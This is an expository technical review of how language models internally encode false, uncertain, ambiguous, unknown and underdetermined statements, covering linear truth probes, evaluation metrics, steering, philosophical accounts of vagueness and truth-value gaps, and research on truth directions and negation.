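# How language models internally represent false, uncertain, ambiguous and underdetermined statements

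## The states to be told apart, and how activations are read

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, by computing how probable each possible next piece is. As it processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers study these with probes, small classifiers that predict some property of the input from the activations alone. Since about 2022, researchers have used probes to look for truth, among other properties. They usually run a model on a few thousand true and false statements, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", and test whether a probe can tell which are true. Probes can often do this for short factual sentences.

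Most such probes have two labels, true and false. These labels do not show whether the model lacks the relevant fact, the sentence has two meanings, or the prompt leaves the matter open. A careful person would not answer "true" in any of these cases, but would look up the fact in the first, ask which meaning the speaker intended in the second, and ask for the missing detail in the third. It is an open question how differently language models encode these cases, and how often a probe meant to detect one detects another instead.

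### Definitions and example sentences

The definitions all depend on the term "reading", which means one of the meanings a sentence can have. Truth and falsehood are properties of readings. A model's credence in a reading is the probability it gives to that reading being true.

| State | Example | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| True | The city of Surat is located in India. | It has one reading, which is the case. |
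| False | The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic. | It has one reading, which is not the case. Palembang is in Indonesia. |
| Uncertain | The city of Dharān is located in Nepal. | The reading is clear (and true), but a small model may give it a credence near 0.5. |
| Unknown | The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates. | Researchers made up both names, so no model has information about them. |
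| Ambiguous | Georgia has more inhabitants than Norway. | This is true of the US state and false of the country in the Caucasus. |
| Underdetermined | Maria is going to Toronto. | The only information is that Maria is visiting one of her sisters, who live in New York, Kingston and Toronto. |
| Vague | A man 1.8 metres in height is tall. | This is a borderline case of "tall". |
| Fictional | The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean. | It holds in a cartoon and nowhere else. |
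| Chance-governed | The next toss of this fair coin will land heads. | Nothing available before the toss settles it. |

The Surat, Palembang, Norminsk and Bikini Bottom sentences come from datasets that Dies, Maynard and colleagues built to compare such cases (*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, 2025).

Whether a statement is uncertain depends on the model. A large model may give the Dharān sentence a credence close to 1, while a model whose training text mentioned the town only twice may give it a credence near 0.5. Researchers therefore cannot use the same list of uncertain sentences for every model. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) illustrates this with "The city of Bissau is in Congo". Researchers can label the sentence false by checking a map, but they cannot tell from the label whether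 the model's training data ever mentioned Bissau.

A model can be uncertain because a statement is unknown, meaning the model has no information about it, or because the evidence conflicts, as when half the web pages on a subject give one date and half another. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define three classes by how much the model's internal knowledge supports a statement. A statement is true for the model if its probability reaches one threshold, false if the probability of its negation reaches another, and neither if both fall short. Their "neither" class includes claims about things absent from the training data, contested claims and underspecified ones. Other studies put different statements in the third class, so the scope of a result about "neither" statements depends on which statements the researchers included.

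The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) defines a sign as ambiguous if it has more than one legitimate interpretation in a language. The source can be a word ("bank", or a name like "Georgia"), the grammar ("superfluous hair remover") or the scope of a word like "every" ("Every woman squeezed a man", which may or may not involve the same man each time). The article distinguishes ambiguity from underspecification. In the example of Maria's journey, which is adapted from the article, "one of her sisters" has a clear meaning but leaves out which sister.

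Underdetermination closely resembles the "neutral" label in natural language inference, a standard task for language models. The model receives a premise and a hypothesis and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open ("neutral").

The statements in the last three rows of the table are easy to misclassify. A vague statement can lack a clear truth value even when all the facts are known. Measuring the man to the millimetre would not settle whether he is "tall". Fictional statements differ from unknown ones in that the model has probably read a lot about the subject. Dies and colleagues label the Bikini Bottom sentence "neither", although it is correct within the cartoon, because their target is truth in the real world. For the coin statement, the correct credence is 0.5, and more training data would not improve on it. Statisticians call this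 aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world, as opposed to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge.

*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) extends the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to language models. It matches factual uncertainty, about whether an answer is true, with the epistemic kind, and places semantic uncertainty, about what a prompt means or how it might continue, nearer the aleatoric kind. The second match is looser, because a few extra words ("Georgia, the US state") remove the ambiguity in the Norway sentence, while no explanation can settle a fair coin toss in advance.

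### One sentence can be in several states

The four states are properties of different things, so they are not competing labels on a single scale. Falsehood depends on the world, so the Palembang sentence is false whichever model processes it. Uncertainty depends on what a particular model has learned. Ambiguity is a property of the sentence and its language, and underdetermination is a relation between a statement and a body of information. Each can therefore change while the others stay the same. Adding a paragraph about Dharān to the training data may remove the uncertainty without changing the sentence. If the prompt also says that Maria's sister in Toronto is the only one at home this week, Maria's destination is settled, but "Maria is going to Toronto" still means the same thing.

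One sentence can therefore have several of these properties at once. "Georgia produces more honey than Norway" is ambiguous, like the sentence about inhabitants, because "Georgia" can mean the US state or the country. If a model's credence in the statement is 0.6 when read as about the state and 0.4 when read as about the country, the model is also uncertain on both readings. Adding "the US state" removes the ambiguity but leaves the model uncertain, with a credence of 0.6. Supplying honey statistics for all three places moves each credence to 0 or 1 but leaves both readings possible, so the model still can't give a simple answer if one is true and the other false.

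Whether a statement is underdetermined can also depend on how an ambiguous sentence is read. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected 1,645 premise–hypothesis pairs, about a third of them ambiguous. They count an ambiguity only if it changes the logical relation between premise and hypothesis. In one pair, the premise is "John and Anna are married" and the hypothesis is that John and Anna are not a couple. The hypothesis is underdetermined if the premise means that both are married, perhaps to other people, but contradicted if it means that they are married to each other.

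Nine crowdworkers who had to choose a single label split five to four between "neutral" and "contradiction". When the researchers rewrote the premise to say "married to each other", all nine chose contradiction. When they rewrote it to say "both married", seven chose neutral. Across the ambiguous examples, such rewriting raised agreement between workers from 0.12 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of people's apparent uncertainty about the answer therefore comes from interpreting the sentences differently.

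### Why a single number is not enough

Many methods reduce a statement to one score between 0 and 1. Suppose a sentence has *n* readings. Let *w* be the weight of a reading, meaning the probability that it is the intended one, and let *p* be the model's credence in it. The weights add up to 1, and the overall score is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

This is the ordinary rule for averaging a probability over cases, with readings as the cases. The Dharān sentence has one reading, with weight 1 and, for a small model, credence 0.5, so it scores 0.5. "Georgia has more inhabitants than Norway" has two readings. If they are equally likely and the model has the populations right, the score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The two sentences get the same score even though the model has every fact it needs for the Georgia sentence and lacks one for the Dharān sentence. The honey sentence also scores 0.5,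 from 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, as does the coin sentence.

When a statement has several readings, their weights and credences cannot be recovered from a single score, which gives only one equation. Two readings have three free quantities (two credences and one weight, since the weights sum to one), and *n* readings have 2*n* − 1.

Ambiguous sentences can also score far from 0.5. "Georgia has more inhabitants than China" is ambiguous in the same way, but it scores 0 because it is false on both readings. A confident score therefore doesn't show that a sentence has only one meaning. A model that doesn't know whether a statement is true also need not give it 0.5. With no clue as to which sister Maria is visiting, a sensible credence in Toronto is one third. For "Norminsk is located in Russia", a model might use the sound of the name and the number of countries in the world, and arrive at almost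 any score. A band around 0.5 would therefore miss both of these statements, though it would include the one about the coin.

Telling these states apart requires at least two quantities, one for how far the readings disagree and one for how unsure the model is within each reading. An entropy-based formula from information theory separates the two for ambiguous questions. The weighted score is not a description of how a model works internally. A network may not store weights and credences separately, or form a list of readings at all.

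### Ambiguity, vagueness and truth-value gaps in philosophy

Philosophers of language mostly resolve a sentence's ambiguity before asking whether what it expresses is true. David Lewis proposed an alternative, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes: an ambiguous statement is true when it is true under every disambiguation. By that rule, neither the sentence about Georgia and Norway nor its negation is true. Michael Tye objected that an ambiguous sentence has no truth value until someone fixes its meaning.

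Vagueness is harder to classify. Vague terms have borderline cases, and Charles Sanders Peirce insisted in 1902 that uncertainty about such cases does not come from the interpreter's ignorance. The encyclopedia article draws two practical contrasts with ambiguity. First, a speaker can resolve an ambiguity by saying which sense they meant, but cannot make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it to. Second, a speaker can still assert "All bachelors are men" after learning that a bachelor can also be a kind of seal, but an honest speaker who learns that a case is borderline will hedge.

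The theories of vagueness then disagree about which of the other states it resembles:

- Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson hold that there is a sharp line between tall and not tall and that nobody can find out where it runs. On this view a vague statement is an uncertain one.
- Many-valued logicians give borderline statements a degree of truth between 0 and 1.
- Supervaluationists hold that a borderline statement has no truth value, though a compound such as "he is tall or he is not tall" is true, because it holds however one sharpens "tall". Kit Fine and Lewis described vagueness in this spirit as a kind of extreme ambiguity among many precise concepts.

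The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* also classes vague words as a form of ambiguity. Kennedy, in *Ambiguity and Vagueness*, treats vagueness and ambiguity as distinct in both their nature and their importance for theories of meaning. Since this dispute is unresolved, the safe course for a probing experiment is to put vague sentences in their own class and compare their activations with those of the other classes.

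Degrees of truth are also easy to mistake for credences. Emerson (2020), in *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*, notes that the two differ little for a single concept, since both are numbers from 0 to 1, but behave differently in whole sentences. If "Donald is bald" has a degree of truth of 0.5, the usual many-valued rules also give 0.5 to "Donald is bald and Donald is not bald". Probability theory gives that contradiction a probability of 0, however unsure one is whether Donald is bald.

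A truth-value gap is a statement that is neither true nor false. Glanzberg (2004) argues against such gaps. The question is whether something fit to be true or false can be neither; Glanzberg points out that shoes and ships are trivially neither, because they are not that sort of thing. P. F. Strawson thought gaps occur when a sentence refers to something that does not exist, as in "The present King of France is bald". Bertrand Russell thought this sentence was simply false. Van Fraassen (1966), in *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic*, worked on a logic for Strawson's idea.

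The city of Norminsk does not exist, so a follower of Russell would call the sentence about it false, while a follower of Strawson would call it neither true nor false. Dies and colleagues in effect side with Strawson, since they hold that their "neither" statements lack a real-world truth value. The threshold definition of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad avoids the choice because it is about whether a statement lacks support in the model, which can happen whatever its truth value.

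Predictions raise a similar question. Aristotle asked whether "Tomorrow there will be a sea-battle" is true or false today, and the same question applies to the coin sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents*, some medieval logicians held that such statements are neither, while Richard of Lavenham, writing around 1380, insisted that they already have a truth value.

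Logicians have also found that a single third value can stand for opposite things. Two well-known three-valued logics, Kleene's and Priest's, have the same tables for "and", "or" and "not", but the third value is naturally read as neither true nor false (a gap) in Kleene's and as both (a glut) in Priest's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* (2010) describes how Dunn and Belnap separated the two in a four-valued logic. Language models offer a loose parallel. A statement about Norminsk has no support for being true or for being false, while "Georgia has more inhabitants than Norway" has good support for both. A probe with one label for everything that is not plainly true or false gives both statements that label.

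### Activations and layers

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for every token, and this vector is called an activation or hidden state. Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, which many of the early truth experiments used, has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each vector. A sentence of twelve tokens therefore produces 480 vectors, and a researcher has to decide which to read.

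Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used patching to choose which activations to read. They ran the model on a prompt that ended with a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and a request for a verdict. They ran it again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved the activations. Then they copied the saved vectors into the Chicago run one at a time and measured how far each copy shifted the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One group of vectors that mattered was at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, which is why many probes read the full stop. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that a signal may not survive intact to the end of the sentence, so they search over all the tokens instead.

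### Linear probes and difference in means

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight of its own, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = θ₁h₁ + θ₂h₂ + … + θ_d h_d + b

Training chooses the weights θ and the constant *b* so that scores are high for one class and low for the other. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), then converts the score to a value between 0 and 1. The weights form a vector with a direction in activation space. If the two classes are true and false statements, this is the truth direction.

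The most common way to choose the weights is logistic regression, which adjusts them to fit the training labels as closely as possible. A simpler method, the difference in means, subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones, so that θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Marks and Tegmark prefer this method where a second feature overlaps with truth in the activations, because logistic regression then avoids the interference by tilting its direction away from that of truth. When the test data resembles the training data, they also correct for how the activations vary within each class.

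A toy case with two numbers per activation shows how such a probe works and how it can fail. Suppose true statements average (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), and a constant of −4 puts a score of zero halfway between the two averages. An activation of (2.5, 4) scores 2 × 2.5 − 4 = 1, which the logistic function turns into 0.73, closer to true than to false. An activation of (2, 1), halfway between the averages, scores zero, which becomes 0.5. So does (2, 9), although it is far from anything in the training data, because the second number doesn't affect the score. If ambiguous sentences differed from uncertain ones only in the second number, the model would encode the difference but the truth probe would not detect it.

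The training data makes this a realistic concern. Marks and Tegmark deliberately built their main datasets from simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous statements. This is sensible for finding a truth direction, but the training examples then don't constrain the score of an ambiguous sentence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add that a probe may output 0.5 because the model is unsure or because the probe is bad at separating statements of that type. We can't tell these cases apart without calibration, which checks the stated probabilities against how often the statements turn out to be true.

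### AUROC, cosine similarity and steering

The usual measure of how well a probe separates two classes is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a random item from the positive class scores higher than a random item from the negative class. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe that gives 0.51 to every true statement and 0.49 to every false one has an AUROC of 1 but is useless as a measure of confidence. Dakhmouche and colleagues therefore report a calibration error alongside AUROC.

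Cosine similarity compares two directions, such as those of a truth probe and an uncertainty probe, by taking the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are close to perpendicular. With 5,120 dimensions, their cosine similarity is typically within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.2 is well above chance for random directions but still a weak resemblance. Real activations are not spread evenly over the space, which can raise this baseline. Two probes with a low cosine similarity may still respond to the same thing, because quite different sets of weights can rank the same sentences in nearly the same order.

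A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses, so researchers can check with steering. They add a multiple of a direction *v* to the activations while the model is running, so that *h* becomes *h* + αv, and observe the output. If adding an "uncertainty" direction makes the model answer "I don't know" more often, the direction has some influence on that behaviour. A large enough push in any direction will disturb the output somehow, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of random directions of the same length.

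## What it means for a probe to confuse two states

The claim that a probe confuses ambiguous statements with unknown ones can mean any of three things:

- Merged labels: the researchers gave both kinds of statement the same label in the training data.
- Merged scores: the probe gives both kinds the same score, although their activations differ.
- Merged activations: the activations themselves don't differ between the two kinds, so no probe could separate them.

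A probe can give two states the same label or score even when the language model encodes them very differently. The confusion would reflect a property of the model only if the model's activations for the two states were the same.

Truth probes with two labels are a common example. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that such a probe has to class every statement as true or false, including one about a made-up city. In their case study, existing probes often labelled such statements with high confidence. That result shows only where these statements' activations fall along one direction.

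### A worked example with three numbers

Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and four kinds of statement had the average activations in the second column below. The remaining columns give the scores from three difference-in-means probes. The scores leave out each probe's constant, which shifts all of that probe's scores equally and so cannot separate the four kinds.

| State | Average activation | True versus false | True versus the rest | Ambiguous versus unknown |
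|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| False | (−1, 1, 0) | −2 | −2/3 | 2 |
| Unknown | (0, −1, 0) | 0 | −2/3 | −2 |
| Ambiguous | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1/3 | 3 |

The true-versus-false probe has the direction (2, 0, 0), so it uses only the first number, which is 0 for both unknown and ambiguous statements. Both therefore score 0, halfway between true and false, although their averages differ in the second and third numbers. Merged labels did not cause this overlap, because the training data contained no unknown or ambiguous statements.

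A researcher might instead train a probe to separate true statements from everything else. The average of the other three rows is (−1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the direction is (4/3, 2/3, −1/3). False statements score −4/3 + 2/3 = −2/3. Unknown statements also score −2/3, all of it from the second number. This probe therefore can't distinguish false statements from unknown ones, though the true-versus-false probe could. Ambiguous statements had the same training label as these two but score 1/3, so statements that share a training label can still get different scores.

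Training a probe on ambiguous and unknown statements alone gives the direction (0, 2, 1), which separates them easily, with ambiguous statements scoring 3 and unknown ones −2. However, plain true and false statements both score 2, much closer to 3 than to −2, so the probe would label them ambiguous when run on ordinary text.

In practice, the activations in each class are spread around their average. If the spread is wide, two classes can overlap so much that no probe sorts individual sentences well, even though the averages differ. Classes can also differ when their averages are the same. Suppose half of the ambiguous sentences had activations near the true average and half near the false one, depending on which reading dominated. Their average would be (0, 1, 0). A group of uncertain statements might have the same average because each one lies near that point. A linear probe would miss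 the difference between the two groups, but a probe with a curved boundary would detect it.

### What counts as a difference in activations

Two different sentences almost never have exactly the same activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that for almost every possible setting of a standard model's weights, two different prompts give different activations at the last token. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts whose activations matched.

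*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues from the same idea that if activations preserve the whole sentence, they contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would teach us about language rather than about the model. Similarly, a powerful enough probe for ambiguity could recover the word "Georgia" from the activations and learn in its own training that the name can refer to two places.

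The useful question is therefore how easily a probe can extract the difference. "Merged activations" has to mean that no reasonably simple probe finds a difference that holds across many sentences. A failed probe is only weak evidence of this, because a different layer, token or type of probe might succeed. Researchers also have no agreed measure of ease. The 2020 paper recommends developing one but does not offer one.

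### Evidence that a model separates two states

The most basic evidence that a model represents two states differently is a probe that correctly sorts new examples of them. The activations must then differ between the two sets of examples, but the difference could reflect only sentence length, topic or vocabulary.

Matched pairs, which differ only in the feature of interest, remove many of these confounds. For example, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) pairs a question about "the film Casino Royale" with the same question about "the 2006 film Casino Royale". A probe can't separate such questions by topic or source dataset, but it can still use anything that differs within the pair. Here, the clear question is longer and contains a year. Similarly, replacing Surat with Norminsk swaps a familiar string of letters for an unfamiliar one.

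Another test is transfer, in which researchers train a probe on one kind of material and test it on another. Success rules out cues that exist only in the training set, but both datasets may share a cue. If researchers invent names for both cities and medicines, for example, odd spelling marks the unknown statements in both. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recall that in their earlier work a published truth probe was over 80% accurate on common facts but fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Failed transfer is also inconclusive, because a model may encode the same distinction differently for different subjects.

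Control tasks measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could only get them right by memorising them. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, while a small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's accuracy on real tags is poor evidence about what ELMo represents.

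A probe that relies on sentence length can be highly selective, because length can help it predict the real labels but not random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property.

Control tasks also handle ambiguous words poorly. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* notes that they give each word the same random tag in every context, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. Control scores depend on the model as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights.

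To test whether a probe relies on word-level cues, researchers can train a classifier on word counts alone and see whether it performs as well as the probe. They can also predict each activation from the word counts, subtract the prediction and probe what is left. If the probe still works, vocabulary does not fully explain its success, although grammar or word order might. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) found that this subtraction removed an apparent separation between kinds of unanswerable question in some models. But the subtraction may also remove the signal researchers are looking for when that signal depends on the word itself, as with the ambiguity of "Georgia".

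These tests concern what a probe can extract. Steering can show whether the model uses the difference, provided that the effect is specific. For example, adding an "ambiguity" direction should produce a question about which Georgia the user means, rather than a claim to know nothing about Georgia. A direction that only makes the model decline more questions of every kind is less informative. Itai and colleagues found that steering for one cause of abstention affected the others, but the model might still encode the causes separately and combine them later, when it produces a response.

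### Why low cosine similarity is weak evidence

For several reasons, a low cosine similarity between the direction found for one state and the direction found for another does not prove that the model encodes the states separately, though researchers sometimes draw that conclusion.

Both directions are estimated from a limited number of sentences. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even two estimates of the same direction will generally have a cosine below 1. Its remedy is to split the data in half, estimate the direction from each half and treat the cosine between the two estimates as the realistic maximum. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports a split-half reliability of only about 0.70 for the directions of single mathematical concepts. If the directions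 for two states had a cosine of 0.6 at that reliability, sampling error could account for most of the gap between 0.6 and 1.

Low cosines also need a baseline. In *From Stories to Features* (2026), the median cosine between a direction for warmth versus coldness and the directions of 1,035 other concepts was 0.163, so a cosine of 0.2 with that direction would be close to typical.

The scores along two perpendicular directions can be equal for every sentence. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) give equal scores if the two numbers in each activation are always equal. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) includes a proof that, in general, perpendicularity does not determine whether two directions give statistically independent scores.

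Finally, part of a direction may have no effect on the rest of the network. If this were true of the third number in the worked example, steering with (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 5) would have identical effects, although the cosine between them is only 0.37. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves a general version of this for small changes to the activations. The paper also uses two methods to extract directions for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in two models. The cosines between the two methods' directions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects on the output were similar. This experiment is less convincing than the proof, because even nearly opposite directions will look equivalent if neither changes the output much. The proof is enough to show that even a successful intervention doesn't identify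 a unique direction that the model uses.

Two probes with high cosine similarity may still detect different things. In the worked example, the true-versus-false and true-versus-the-rest directions have a cosine of 0.87, but only the true-versus-false probe separates false statements from unknown ones. Comparing both probes' scores on the same new sentences, including examples of every state, is more informative than the cosine.

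### From decoding to representation

A model can carry information that its answers do not reflect. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-J, a 2021 model, on true and false claims. The model's answers were 50.4% correct, about chance, while a linear probe on its activations reached 71.0%. The probe had learned from many labelled examples, so it may have combined clues that the model never combined when answering. A model may also use a feature that a particular probe fails to find.

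The philosopher Jacqueline Harding addresses this gap in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* with three criteria for saying that a model represents a property: Information, Use and Misrepresentation. Information requires that a probe can predict the property for new inputs. Use requires that the model draws on this information to perform a task. A researcher can test this by making the activation less informative about the property, leaving everything else in it unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way.

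Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing information about whether the subject is singular changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1% of the time, the removal has damaged something else.

Misrepresentation requires that an activation can be wrong about a particular input, so that correcting it would improve the output. In this sense, the model can confuse two states, and not only a probe. Suppose a model usually asks for clarification when a question is ambiguous, but answers a question about Georgia without asking whether it means the country or the US state. If shifting the activation towards "ambiguous" makes the model ask, the model had misrepresented the question as clear. If the activations carried no information about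 ambiguity for any question, there would be no representation of ambiguity that could be wrong.

The condition that everything else stays unchanged is hard to satisfy. Harding notes that a common way of deleting a property, removing the directions that probes use to predict it, can also disturb other properties. When two properties go together in the training data, it may even be indeterminate which one the model represents. This is a serious problem for unknown statements, because made-up things nearly always have unfamiliar names.

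*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion as unnecessary. The first objection has some merit, but tying representation to a task is useful for ambiguity. A model may use information about ambiguity when asked whether a question is ambiguous, but ignore it when asked the question itself.

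Herrmann and Levinstein address the narrower question of when an internal representation of truth resembles a belief. They propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about statements that the model should get right, given its training data.
- Coherence: it treats logically related statements consistently, and rephrasing a statement makes no difference.
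- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one would expect of a belief, to determine the output.

Accuracy is of limited help with these states because researchers can measure it only on unambiguous statements already known to be true or false. Among such statements, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe that detects one of these properties would look like a truth probe until someone tried it on obscure or contested statements.

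Researchers can test coherence on more statements, because they don't need to know the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many properties other than belief would pass such a test. They also think use is hard to test, because an accurate representation of truth would help a model produce deceptive text as much as honest text.

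One objection to the uniformity criterion is that a model might track truth piecemeal, with a different direction for each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but defend the criterion partly because a scattered representation would be of little use to researchers. They also acknowledge that many theories of belief don't require internal representations. Unlike Harding, they see no need for a separate misrepresentation criterion, because any representation of truth can assign a statement the wrong value.

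A probe could meet all four criteria on clear statements and still fail to distinguish ambiguity from uncertainty. Scores of 0.5 each for a statement and its negation are coherent whether the statement is ambiguous or uncertain.

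## Falsehood: what truth directions separate

Falsehood is the easiest of these states to study with probes, because researchers can label a statement false without knowing anything about the model. A probe trained only on true and false statements learns a direction that separates them. How to interpret its output on any other statement depends on what that direction tracks, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this varies with the layer, the prompt and the kind of statement.

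### The first truth probes, 2022–2024

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth without using any labels. For each yes–no question they wrote two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and ran a model on both. They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No", so that a probe could not separate the pair by the last word alone. The probe gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average of this loss:

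loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so it assumes that "Yes" and "No" are exact opposites. A probe could satisfy this term by assigning 0.5 to every answer, so the second term rewards confidence. It is zero only when one of the two probabilities is zero. Burns and colleagues compare it to the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false.

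A pair with probabilities of 1 and 0 therefore has no loss, while a pair at 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. If the activations don't help the probe distinguish between the two answers, the loss is lowest, at 0.2, when both probabilities are 0.4, although they then no longer add up to 1. The method thus pushes the probe to choose one answer in every pair. That is reasonable for the "clear-cut" questions that Burns and colleagues had in mind, but it would be a mistake for a question about Georgia whose answer depends on whether it means the country or the US state.

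The method averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. But the loss doesn't refer to truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method relies on truth being the most prominent difference left within each pair once the "Yes"/"No" difference is removed. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that unsupervised probes fail when another feature is more prominent.

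In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network on statements labelled true or false. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that the network had three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and that its input was activations from one of five layers of OPT-6.7B or Llama-2-7B. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, to rule out cues specific to one topic. Levinstein and Herrmann later found that it failed on negated versions of the statements.

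Marks and Tegmark suspected that such probes had learned features that only correlate with truth in the training data. They built sets of statements that each followed one template, such as city locations, Spanish translations and comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"), and used the difference in means to find a direction for each set. When they plotted the activations of LLaMA-2-13B and 70B along the two directions of greatest variation, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. But the direction of separation sometimes differed between datasets. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13B model but in the same direction in the 70B model.

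All these probes were trained on material with a definite answer. Marks and Tegmark used some ambiguous, malformed or controversial statements, but only for testing, and each one still had a true or false label. Most later studies reuse these datasets, so they have the same restriction.

### Why probes fail on "not"

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explained the failures on negated statements with a second direction. True and false statements differ in the same way along a general truth direction, whether or not they contain "not". Their difference along the second direction, a polarity direction, reverses when the statements are negated.

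Some algebra shows how this produces the failures. Call the general direction *g* and the polarity direction *p*, and suppose that they are perpendicular. Relative to the overall average, the four kinds of statement then have these activations:

- affirmative and true: g + p
- affirmative and false: −g − p
- negated and true: g − p
- negated and false: −g + p

A difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative statements has the direction g + p. It gives a true negated statement the score (g + p)·(g − p) = |g|² − |p|², and a false one the opposite score, so it classifies negated statements correctly only if g is longer than p. Training on affirmative and negated statements together removes this dependence, because p cancels out of the averages and leaves g.

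| Longer component | Angle between the affirmative and negated truth directions | Affirmative-trained probe on negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity | More than 90° | Reverses true and false |
| Neither | 90° | At chance |
| General | Less than 90° | Correct |

Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations in early layers, then at right angles to it, and finally the same. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured this change in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on new sentences of the same form. On negated sentences, its AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one.

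At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues analysed, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more than the polarity direction. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing.

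The size of the model seems to matter as well. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, in eight Llama models:

| Models | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
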